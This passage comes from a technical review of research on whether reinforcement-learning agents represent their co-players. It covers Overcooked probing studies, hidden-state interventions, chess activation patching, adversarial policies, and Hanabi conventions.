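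It is also unclear how many of the 46 partners were new to the agents. The waiting times used in testing allow only 25 pairs, so at least 21 partners must have had other waiting times. The soup-production tests are therefore better evidence of adaptation to unfamiliar partners than the probes are.

### What the probes could have picked up

The probe for time t took as input the average of the hidden states from the start of the game up to t, rather than the hidden state at t alone. This average can reveal a partner's speed even if the agent has no memory of that speed.

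Suppose that a unit responds only to the current image and is active whenever cooked soup is waiting in the pot, which happens on 30% of steps with a fast server and 50% with a slow one. A probe that reads the unit at a single step can distinguish the two servers with 60% accuracy. If the steps were independent, a probe that reads the unit's average activity would reach about 85% accuracy over 25 steps and about 98% over 100. Successive steps in a real game are far from independent, so accuracy would still rise, but more slowly. The increase in probe accuracy during the game is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself gathers information about its partner.

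Mon-Williams and colleagues could have checked this by fitting the same probes to the memoryless agent's averaged activations or to averaged observations, or by probing the hidden state at single steps. The main agent played better than the memoryless one, so memory helped, but it could have helped with other parts of cooking.

The average hidden state may also reflect the main agent's own decisions. The hidden state probably encodes which subtask the partner is currently doing, so its average would indicate how much time the partner has spent on each. Since the main agent tended to give its partners the subtask they were faster at, this share of time would also indicate which subtask that was.

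The agent's allocation must depend on the partner in some way, but a very simple rule could be enough. For example, the agent could leave the partner on its current subtask while it keeps moving, and switch it after four steps without movement. A partner with waiting times of two and eight would soon end up on its faster subtask and stay there. The agent would have to remember only the last few steps, yet a probe on the averaged hidden states could identify which subtask the partner was better at. The probes had to predict both waiting times, which they could not recover from this record alone, although a rough guess might still earn partial credit if the accuracy score allowed it.

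The differences between hidden states might also come from the pace of the work. If the partner is slow to serve, cooked soup waits in the pot, and if it is slow to prepare ingredients, the pot stays empty. A hidden state that tracks the pot and the deliveries would therefore differ between partners. The total number of soups could not explain everything, because the researchers' maps of the hidden states also showed a pattern related to the difference between the partner's serving and preparation speeds. Two partners with opposite strengths might produce equally many soups but would still leave the kitchen in different states along the way.

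To rule out these explanations, one would need to show that

I(h; z | a, k) > 0

where h is the hidden state, z the partner's speeds, a the history of subtask choices and k the history of the kitchen, including deliveries but excluding the partner's movements. In practice, this means fitting one probe to a and k and another to a, k and h, and checking whether the second does better on new games. Mon-Williams and colleagues do not report such a test.

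They suggest a different experiment for future work, in which the agent starts a game with its final hidden state from an earlier game. If the agent then adapts faster to the same partner than it does from a blank state, the hidden state contains something useful about that partner. Pairing the agent with a partner of the opposite strengths would be even more informative, because an agent that relied on a stored estimate should begin by giving this partner the wrong job.

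### Why the agent without influence came last

The agent without influence met as many kinds of partner as the main agent, but its hidden state revealed less about them than the hidden state of an agent trained with only one kind. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges when agents can influence what their partners do. This makes sense because an agent that can't change its partner's job has less use for knowing which job suits that partner.

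The partner's speed may still be of some use to the ego agent. The ego agent chooses its own actions, and preparing ingredients may be a better choice when its partner prepares them slowly than when its partner is fast. Encoding the partner's speed may also help the agent estimate value, as in capture-the-flag, because a fast partner means more soup to come. This applies if the value function reads the same hidden state as the policy, which is common in such agents.

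Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that learning to predict reward can be enough for an encoder to distinguish between opponents. The policy's training does not alter their encoder. They fitted a linear classifier to its output to identify which opponent the agent was facing. In a simplified poker game, a predator-prey game and a foraging game, the classifier did better than chance and better than one fitted to an untrained encoder. In poker, the classifier fitted to the untrained encoder stayed near chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training. This makes the low score of the agent without influence more puzzling.

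A difference between the games may explain part of this. This agent could not choose its partner's subtask, so the researchers switched the subtask automatically at the halfway point to let the agent observe both. If the recorded games also had this switch, the partner performed only one subtask during the first 200 steps. Until the switch, no network could have learned the partner's speed at the other subtask by observation, so a probe for that speed should have stayed near chance. The other two agents could change the subtask whenever they liked and observe both speeds much earlier.

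The handicap would persist after the switch, because the probes use hidden states averaged from the start of the game. At step 300, two thirds of those states come from before the partner began its second subtask. The time spent on each subtask would also be the same for every partner, so a record of the agent's own choices in its hidden state could not reveal the partners' strengths. This agent might therefore have ranked last in the probe results even if its network encoded what it saw as well as the others did.

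Another possibility is that the agent learned to ignore speed during training. It trained with many partners whose speed it could barely influence, and a network may learn to filter out variation that does not affect its choices. The single-partner agent never encountered such variation, so its training would not have taught it to filter it out. This would explain the order without any flaw in the comparison, and it would support the view that influence matters.

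Recording one set of games and feeding the same observations to all three networks would separate the two explanations. If the agent without influence still scored lowest, the difference would come from how training had changed the network. Training several copies of each agent would also help, because the published comparison seems to use one network for each agent and layout.

### Changing partners halfway through

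Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent can adjust when its partner changes during a game. They trained a separate agent in games of 600 steps. In half of these games, a new partner took over at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, the agent always started with a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving, then switched at step 300 to one that was slow at preparing and fast at serving.

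In all three layouts tested, soup production recovered after the agent's partner changed. The agent had its first partner spend most of its time preparing and its second spend most of its time serving. The agent's average hidden state after the change also came to resemble its average in games played with the second kind of partner throughout.

The behaviour is good evidence that the agent responds to its current partner. An agent that fixed its allocation early in the game would have kept giving the new partner the slower job. The change in the hidden state is weaker evidence, because the allocation and the state of the kitchen changed at the same time. Since training included partner replacements, the experiment does not show that an agent used to one partner per game would adjust as well.

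### Blind cooks

In a further experiment, the ego agent could not see its partner. It received only its own position and orientation and the object it was holding. The partner could only prepare ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it acted at random. Three of the six test partners acted randomly on 0%, 5% or 10% of steps, and the other three on 90%, 95% or 100%.

Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game on average. Recurrent agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and memoryless agents 1.08. Each average covers 300 games, one for each combination of five layouts, six partners and ten starting conditions.

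A blind agent could infer something about its partner from the results of its own actions. If it takes an empty bowl to a pot it has not filled and gets soup, another agent must have cooked it. If it tries to move and stays where it is, its partner may be in the way. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but their evidence is the number of soups, and they report no probe on the blind agents' hidden states.

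The averages have a simpler explanation than adaptation. Suppose the single-partner agent relies on its partner to prepare ingredients, and delivers 11.6 soups with a competent partner and none with an incompetent one, for an average of 5.8. An agent trained with varied partners might learn to do all the work itself and deliver about 9.4 soups with any of them, without distinguishing between them. To test for adaptation, one would compare that agent's behaviour and soup count with competent partners to those with incompetent partners.

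The memoryless agent's low score also has little to do with partners. An agent that sees only itself will struggle to make soup, even when alone, if it can't remember how many onions it has put in the pot.

### Skill, goals and strategies in other agents

Other recent agents have also learned lasting properties of the players they meet. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect, but each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Agents trained against a mixed pool of opponents learned to identify their opponent during the game and choose a best response to it, and pairs of these agents came to cooperate. When the researchers made the opponents less varied, or told the agents at the start whom they were facing, the agents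 ended up defecting against each other. This supports the idea that agents need to infer who their co-players are when those co-players vary. The evidence is behavioural, so it does not show what form the inference takes inside the network.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, probed Overcooked agents for representations of their partner's skill. They trained partners by self-play in many kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. The ego agent then trained with these frozen copies. Its recurrent network was also trained to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

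A linear classifier on the agent's activations predicted whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. Its accuracy was above chance and rose during the game. Unlike the probes of Mon-Williams and colleagues, it used activations from one time step at a time, so the rise cannot come from averaging over steps. The rise could still reflect the state of the kitchen, since a late-stage partner gets more cooking done.

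The same classifier showed no such improvement for an agent trained by self-play. That agent had neither varied partners nor the prediction objective, so the lack of either could explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with varied partners but without the prediction objective, and these played less well. They report only the performance of these agents, so it remains unclear whether varied partners are enough for an agent to encode a partner's skill, which applying the classifier to them would show.

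Zhang and colleagues also tested the classifier in games with 73 human participants. The players it classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. They describe the match as loose, but this is a harder test than new games with the same artificial partners, because nobody had fitted the classifier to human play. They also note that the activations capture a partner's broad level of skill and not their finer intentions.

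A small experiment in the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* comes closer to a reward-only test, although it concerns the partner's goal instead of its ability. Two recurrent agents have to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. Each is given only its own goal, and neither has an objective that concerns the other. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor with an F1 score of 0.344 at the first step, about chance, and 0.903 by step five.

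By then, however, the partner may have been close to its corridor or already inside it, and the post reports no probe on the observations. The two agents also shared one network, and the author warns that the probe may have succeeded because of these shared weights. OpenAI Five's predictions of copies of itself have the same difficulty. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided it by giving the partner its own networks.

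### Explicit models in the same kitchen

Other researchers build the model of the partner into the system. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) represents a partner in Overcooked as a list of ten capabilities. One type of partner cannot handle vegetables, another cannot cut or deliver, and a third cannot handle plates or deliver. According to the study, Overcooked allows many joint plans that work about equally well. Two cooks can therefore each know exactly what the other can do and still fail to coordinate, because they follow different conventions.

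Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, model strategies instead of abilities. They first train ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs develop different habits. They then measure how similar two pairs A and B are by

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

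where J is the average reward of the two agents in brackets. If members of different pairs earn as much together as with their own partners, s is 1. An algorithm uses these similarities to sort the pairs into groups, and the researchers train a specialist for each group, which learns a best response to the partners in it.

The added module chooses the specialist. It uses recurrent networks to predict the partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot, from the history of the ego agent's observations. Each group has its own predictor, trained only on that group, and a global predictor is trained on all the groups. At every step, the system adds up how far each group's predictions have diverged from the global ones since the start of the game, and gives control to the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

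Suppose one group of partners usually brings onions to the left pot and another to the right pot. After watching a new partner for a while, the global predictor gives a 90% probability that it will use the right pot next. The predictor for the right-pot group gives 95%, and the one for the left-pot group gives 10%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the global prediction is about 0.02 for the right-pot predictor and 1.76 for the left-pot predictor, so the system picks the specialist for right-pot partners.

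The system relies on the global predictor, a recurrent network that must infer the kind of partner from the history. It never compares the group predictors with what the partner did. The global predictor is not trained to name the group, so an explicit system can contain an implicit representation of the partner's type, although here the training objective is to predict the partner rather than to make soup.

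Ni and colleagues compared their system with a single best-response agent trained with all the partners. The system matched or beat this agent in six of seven layouts with a full view of the kitchen, and in all seven with a partial view. They show the size of the gains only in charts. When they increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in one difficult layout, both methods improved and the gap between them widened.

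They attribute this to a single agent's tendency to settle for a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. They illustrate it with a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. He gains a point if he is right, loses one if he is wrong, and scores zero if he declines to guess. Each Alice has her own code, and Bob sees the true number after every round, so he could learn the code over 16 rounds. A single Bob did about as well as the explicit system when there were few Alices in training, but with many he failed to adapt to the variety and fell behind.

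This does not settle whether an explicit model is better than the kind of agent Mon-Williams and colleagues studied. Ni and colleagues do not say whether their single best-response agent has a recurrent network. If it lacks memory, it can't learn a partner's habits during a game, and some of the explicit system's gain could come from memory alone. The explicit system also has several specialists, each of which seems to get as much training as the single agent. A fair comparison would give a recurrent agent the same partners and the same total training.

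## Whether agents act on the information that can be decoded

A probe can recover a partner's speed from an agent's hidden state even if the agent doesn't use that information to choose its actions. Suppose the policy computes its action scores as Wh + b, where h is the hidden state, and a probe finds the partner's speed along a direction w for which Ww = 0. Then W(h + αw) = Wh for any number α, so changing the speed encoded along w doesn't change the action scores.

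The value function may still depend on w, but in most designs it is not used to choose actions after training. A capture-the-flag agent could therefore encode whether its teammate has the flag only because this helps it estimate value, and never act on that information. In a recurrent network, the information could also reach the policy indirectly, by influencing later hidden states. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the hidden state, the input or the co-player.

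### Silencing units or directions

The most direct method is to silence the unit or direction that carries the information. For a direction ŵ of length 1, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (ŵ·h − m)ŵ

where m is the average of ŵ·h over many games. After the edit, the hidden state has the same value along ŵ at every step, whatever the co-player does. Using the average is safer than using zero, which may be a value that the network never meets in normal play.

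A specific change in behaviour after the edit would show that the agent uses the information. If the edited direction encodes whether the teammate has the flag, the agent should respond less to a teammate with the flag but steer and tag as well as before. A lower score alone would be weak evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network can make it play worse.

To control for such general damage, an experimenter can move the hidden state along random directions, each time by the same distance as in the real edit. Merely silencing the random directions would usually be too small a change. In a hidden state with 128 units, a random direction carries on average 1/128 of the total variance. If the probe's direction carries a tenth of the variance, silencing it typically moves the hidden state about 3.6 times as far (√12.8) as silencing a random direction. If the real edit were no different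 from the random ones, it would have a 1% chance of affecting behaviour more than all of 99 random edits.

Even this control may be too lenient, because most random directions mix many units and the rest of the network may be insensitive to such directions. A stricter control would be to remove a direction that encodes some other fact equally well, such as the agent's own position.

If silencing a probe's direction doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent may still use the information, because the hidden state may hold it in more than one place. Suppose one unit carries z + n, where z is a fact about the co-player and n is noise, and a second unit carries only n, with both z and n averaging zero. The best linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers z exactly. Silencing that probe's direction leaves both units at n + z/2, so the network could still extract a noisy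 version of z from either one. A new probe fitted after the edit would detect the remaining information.

Some experiments described as interventions change only the recorded data. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to visit a set of spheres in a rewarded order, which they could learn by watching an expert co-player. The researchers found a "social neuron" in the agent's memory that marks whether the expert is present. To test this neuron, according to the preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), they recorded the 512 activations of the agent's memory over 200 episodes and trained a classifier to predict the expert's presence. They then replaced the social neurons in the test data with random numbers, or kept them and replaced all the others.

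The classifier could reliably predict the expert's presence from the social neurons alone. But the agent never played with these neurons altered, so the test shows where the information is, but not whether the agent acts on it. The agent had also trained on an extra objective, predicting the co-player's position, so this is a case of explicit agent modelling. In an agent trained without that objective, the classifier did poorly and the researchers found no social neurons.

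Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, disrupted activity in the agents themselves. They first recorded neurons in pairs of interacting mice and looked for activity that the two animals shared. If the matrices X and Y hold the two animals' activity over time, with the averages subtracted, the method decomposes their cross-covariance:

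XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

The first columns of U and V give one weighted sum of neural activity for each animal, with weights that maximize the covariance between the two sums. Later columns give further pairs of sums. The researchers kept the pairs that were more correlated than pairs from data with shuffled times. They then extended this approach to artificial agents and found that shared activity emerged during training as the agents began to interact. When they selectively disrupted the components that contribute to this shared activity, the agents' social actions fell substantially.

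This shows that the components matter for social behaviour, but not necessarily that they carry information about the other agent. If one agent chases another, the activity that drives the chasing will covary with the activity that drives the fleeing, so it will count as shared. Disrupting it would stop the chase even if it only encoded the first agent's own movements. In the mice, the shared activity of one type of neuron did reflect both the animal's own behaviour and its partner's. To test whether an agent uses such information about its partner, an experiment would have to measure more than how often social actions occur. If the disrupted components provide that information, the agent's remaining social actions should also match its partner's behaviour less closely.

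### Replacing the hidden state

An experimenter can also replace information rather than erase it. For example, two Overcooked games might reach the same visible situation, one with a partner that serves quickly and the other with a partner that serves slowly. The experimenter copies the agent's hidden state from the first game into the second and lets the agent continue. If the agent relies on a stored estimate of its partner's speed, it should now leave the serving to the slow partner. Both hidden states come from normal play, so this edit is less likely than silencing to put the network in a state it has never been in.

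However, the copied hidden state also carries everything else the agent retained from the first game, such as how many onions it had put in the pot. The mismatch could disrupt its play whoever the partner is. As a control, the experimenter should copy hidden states between games with the same kind of partner. If D is the resulting change in the agent's action probabilities, the evidence for use is the difference

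D(different partner) − D(same partner)

The best time to measure the effect of copying a hidden state is soon after the copy, before new observations overwrite the state. Mon-Williams and colleagues proposed a version of this experiment, which starts a game with the final hidden state from an earlier game.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied a more precise form of replacement, called activation patching, to the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network receives a single board position and outputs a probability for every legal move, without external search. It learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier network. Because its only input is the board, it has no information about a particular opponent, but it could represent the opponent's best reply.

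The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can replace one square's activations at a time. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a much smaller network does not. For each puzzle, they created a second board by making a small change, such as moving one piece, that spoils the winning move but hardly affects the smaller network's choice. They then copied one square's activations from the changed board into the network while it processed the original board, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives that move.

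Patching the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the immediate move. Those effects averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The network therefore uses information stored on the square of its own later move, and the effect is not just general damage from replacing a square's activations.

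The researchers also removed single connections within attention heads, the components that move information between squares using a weight for each pair. In one head, they set to zero the weight that carries information from the square of the player's later move to the square of the immediate move. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, although it was a far bigger edit.

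Patching showed no similar role for the square of the opponent's reply. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing on the square the player has just moved to, so patching cannot separate the two moves. In the remaining puzzles, the reply lands on a different square, but that square did not stand out.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, and that removing information about it might not make the player's first move look worse. The opponent's best reply is, by definition, the one that leaves the player worst off. Without that information, the network would evaluate the winning move against a weaker reply, so the move would look at least as good as before and its log odds would not fall.

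A better test of whether the network uses a representation of its opponent's reply would need positions where a move looks good but fails only because of one strong reply. If the network uses its representation of that reply, removing the representation should make it choose the failing move. More generally, changing what an agent encodes about another player can affect its behaviour only when that information would change its choice.

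Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer puzzles and grouped them by which moves land on the same square. Patching showed that the player's own moves matter up to the seventh move of the sequence, counting both sides' moves, although the effect was weaker in some kinds of puzzle. An opponent's reply that landed on a square no other move used did not play a significant direct role in any group. However, probes suggested that the network contained information about the opponent's first and second replies.

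The opponent's replies can therefore be decoded, but there is no clear evidence that the network uses them. Cruz notes that patching can miss indirect effects spread over several components. The network may also use the reply to work out the player's later move, which is often good only after that reply. If it does this in an earlier layer, patching the reply's square in other layers would have little effect.

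*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move has only a residual probability in the network's output. It argues that look-ahead still works normally in these puzzles, but learned priors override it. If the network gives the correct move a probability of 10%, an edit that lowers the move's log odds by 1.88 would reduce this to under 2%. The network's first choice would not change, however, if another move was already far ahead. An effect on log odds can therefore show that information contributes to the output even when it does not decide which move the network plays.

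### Masking the co-player in the input

A simpler intervention removes the co-player from the agent's observation instead of editing the hidden state. If the agent then plays differently, its policy may depend on what it sees of the co-player, but the change could also come from unfamiliar input, since a trained agent may never have seen a game without a co-player. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran a different experiment with their blind cooks, which were trained without sight of a partner from the start and so could learn to manage without that information.

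In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) masked simulated humanoid robots' observations of their opponents. In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each observes the positions of the other's joints. The researchers replaced the runner's observation of the blocker with a fixed one, typical of the blocker's position at the start of a game.

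The runner played against a normal blocker and an adversarial one. The adversarial blocker had trained only against this runner, whose network stayed fixed, and for less than 3% as long as the runner had trained. It falls to the ground and lies in contorted positions, never standing up, and the runner fails to get past it in most games. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
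|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The normal blocker won 31 percentage points more often against the masked runner than against the unmasked one, a difference that chance cannot explain with 1,000 games for each pairing. Masking probably did not damage the runner's general ability to run, because the same masked runner reached the line in 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. The runner normally uses the blocker's position, which helps against a blocker that stands and tries to stop it.

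Against the adversarial blocker, using the same information makes the runner lose. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have this effect by using blockers that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so the adversarial blocker's particular movements must cause the losses. An agent can therefore do worse by acting on information about a co-player than it would without that information.

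The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the victims' activations against a normal opponent and used it to estimate how typical their activations were against other opponents. Adversarial opponents produced activations far outside the normal range, so a probe fitted to normal games might be inaccurate against them. The same kind of model could also help check whether an edit to the hidden state has made the network's activations abnormal.

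The runner in *You Shall Not Pass* has no memory, and its input includes the blocker's position at every step. Masking therefore shows that the runner's policy responds to what it currently observes of the blocker. To test whether an agent uses a stored representation, an experimenter would need an agent with memory and would have to mask the co-player only after the agent had observed it. If the agent still avoided the place where the unseen opponent was likely to be, it would have to be using information it had retained.

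### Swapping the co-player

The last method changes the co-player without altering the agent's network or what it can observe. If the agent adapts to the new co-player, its behaviour depends in some way on which co-player it has. Matiisen and colleagues did this with their "Sheldon" agents, and Mon-Williams and colleagues did it by replacing a cook halfway through the game.

The agent may be responding to the state of the kitchen rather than to its new partner, a problem that also affected the Overcooked probes. One control would reproduce the partner's effects on the kitchen without a visible partner. If the agent adapts just as well, it didn't need to observe the partner.

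Bhoopchand and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using an expert that could help the agent only by example. In their game, the agent earns reward for visiting spheres in a particular cyclic order or in its exact reverse. The expert demonstrated one direction in one episode and the opposite direction in another. The spheres and their rewards were the same in both, so a preference for the demonstrated direction must come from watching the expert. An agent that always went in the same direction would match the expert in only half of the episodes. The trained agent matched the expert's direction in every cycle it completed over 1,000 trials.

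The agent also kept to the demonstrated route after the expert had left, so it must have stored information from the expert. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent later repeated the mistake on its own. Without a demonstration, the agent could not solve the task. General damage cannot explain these results, because nobody altered the agent.

Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the agent may have remembered either a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres, and the results do not show which. In either case, the agent needs to remember where to go next after the expert leaves, but not who showed it the way. The experiment is strong evidence that the agent learns from its co-player, but it does not link this learning to the social neuron. Silencing that neuron during play would test whether the agent needs it to follow the expert, or to switch to its own memory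 when the expert disappears.

The researchers also measured how much an agent depends on the expert in general:

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three values of A are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent, and present for only the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has a CT of 0.75, because it scores E when the expert is always present, E/2 when the expert is present for half the time, and 0 alone. An agent that both follows and remembers perfectly has a CT of 1.

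In a small, simple world, one agent's CT rose to nearly 1 during training and then fell back towards zero, while its score kept rising. The agent needed the expert's example early in training, but it later learned to discover the rewarded order by trying the spheres itself and could do as well without the expert. A test of whether an agent uses information about another agent may therefore give different results at different stages of training.

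### Earlier findings without an intervention

Several findings from the games discussed earlier, including the capture-the-flag neuron for a teammate with the flag, rest on recordings of agents playing normally. To test whether the agent uses this neuron, an experimenter could hold it at its "teammate has the flag" level when the teammate has nothing, and count how often the agent goes to wait in the opponents' base. As a control, the experimenter could do the same with other neurons whose activity varies as much. If only the agent's estimate of future reward changed, the neuron would probably contribute to the value function rather than the policy.

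Raiman and colleagues' decoders for OpenAI Five also provide no evidence that the agent acts on its forecasts of enemy attacks. Because these decoders are nonlinear, there is no single direction to remove. An experimenter could instead adjust the hidden state in small steps until the decoder no longer predicts an attack, then check whether the heroes stop defending the tower. This might change the decoder's output without removing the information, so the experimenter should also check that a second, separately trained decoder no longer predicts an attack.

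Chen and colleagues decoded from their hiders whether the seeker could see them, but no intervention has tested whether the hiders use this information. If a hider does use it, silencing the corresponding direction in its internal representation should make it react the same way to a seeker facing it and one facing away.

Swapping co-players changed the behaviour of both the landmark agents and the Overcooked cooks. But neither Matiisen and colleagues nor Mon-Williams and colleagues edited the hidden state, so the information their probes detected may not be what the agents used to adapt.

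## Ways to play well without representing the other players

The landmark agents and the Overcooked cooks did better when they adjusted to new partners. In other games, an agent can score well without any information about who its co-players are or what they intend. How well this works depends on the game, and some of these agents do very badly with co-players unlike those they trained with.

### Safe play

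In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose that each player has a finite number of moves and may choose among them at random. If A is the table of the first player's payoffs, and the vectors p and q contain the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, the first player earns pᵀAq on average. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, states that

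max_p min_q pᵀAq = min_q max_p pᵀAq

The left-hand side is the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee against every possible opponent. The right-hand side is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Both equal the value of the game. Each player therefore has a strategy that secures this value, and finding that strategy requires the payoff table but no knowledge of the opponent's habits.

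In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player that chooses each move a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the other player does, so it earns 0 on average against anyone. Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The three possible replies earn

- rock: ½·0 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·1 = 0
- paper: ½·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·(−1) = 0.25
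- scissors: ½·(−1) + ¼·1 + ¼·0 = −0.25

Always playing paper against this opponent earns 0.25 a round, while uniform play still earns 0. An agent needs to know about the opponent only to get this gain, and if the two have never met, it needs memory to learn how the opponent plays. After 30 rounds, the opponent will have played rock about 15 times, but a uniform player also plays rock 15 or more times in about 4% of 30-round matches.

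Exploitation is also risky, since a player that always chooses paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors. A cautious player could choose paper on a fraction ε of rounds and play uniformly on the rest. On average, it would earn 0.25ε a round against the original opponent and lose at most ε a round against any other.

Safe play still requires some information about the opponent. A minimax player can ignore only how a particular opponent differs from others. In a pursuit game, it has to know where the opponent is, and in poker it has to consider what the bets suggest about the hidden cards.

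Nobody can compute exact minimax play for the largest games, but some programs approximate it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites counterfactual regret minimisation, which has been used to beat professional poker players, and related methods that work for the board game Stratego.

The guarantee is worth little when players have to cooperate. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A player can guarantee itself an average of at most 0.1 points, by choosing at random, whereas two players who have agreed on a lever earn 1 point every time.

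### Conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the lever game and a training method called other-play. Agents that train together in self-play soon settle on one lever and earn the full point. Neither needs to infer anything about the other during the game, because training has already fitted its weights to the partner's choice. Two agents from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they earn nothing when paired. The landmark agents had a similar problem when a partner occupied their favourite landmark.

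Hu and colleagues studied conventions on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of each colour in order, and the maximum score is 25. A player can use a turn to give a hint that points out all of another player's cards of one colour or rank. Partners can give hints an additional, private meaning.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. They compared self-play scores with cross-play scores, for which they paired agents from different runs of the same method. SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) was then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether their own cards were playable.

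| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they do not indicate how well an agent will play with a partner it did not train with. In one pair of SAD agents, one used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other understood it as "play your second card".

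These agents did need some inference. To interpret a hint, a player has to work out what it implies about its own hand:

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hint | hand) × P(hand)

P(hint | hand) depends on the partner's policy. It never changes with a familiar partner, so the network can learn a fixed rule for interpreting hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes Hanabi as requiring agents to reason about their partners' beliefs and intentions. A good player may well keep track of what its partner has been told. Low cross-play scores show only that whatever the agents learned about partners was specific to the ones they trained with.

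Other-play prevents some private conventions from forming. It trains the agent to maximise

E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a private meaning for "blue" is useless if the partner's blue may be the agent's red. In a version of the lever game where one of the ten levers pays only 0.9, other-play chooses that lever. It is the only one that two strangers can single out, and guessing among the nine better levers would earn 0.11 on average.

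Agents trained with other-play therefore cooperate with strangers by avoiding arbitrary choices. They don't need to learn anything about the stranger during the game, so a high cross-play score doesn't prove that they model their partners. The auxiliary task, which concerned only the agent's own cards, raised the cross-play score even more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents acting on what the cards are rather than on private signals.

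*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) shows how conventions affect scores in three-player Hanabi. Its simplest agent, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36. The agent without conventions therefore scored about 3.5 points lower with familiar partners but about 3 points higher with unfamiliar ones.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The humans averaged 15.75 with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. That self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its score with those agents was a poor predictor of its score with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem in the game Yokai by pairing other-play agents that differ in network design and other implementation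 details.

Training with varied partners does not automatically solve the problem. Hu and colleagues trained a population of Hanabi agents together, and its members still did badly in cross-play. A population can presumably settle on shared conventions just as a pair can.

A convention can also be as simple as which way to step aside. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The agent had learned to rely on players moving around each other clockwise. The training method was designed to rule out partners that merely sabotage the game, so the low score suggests a real weakness in the agent.

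### Reacting to positions

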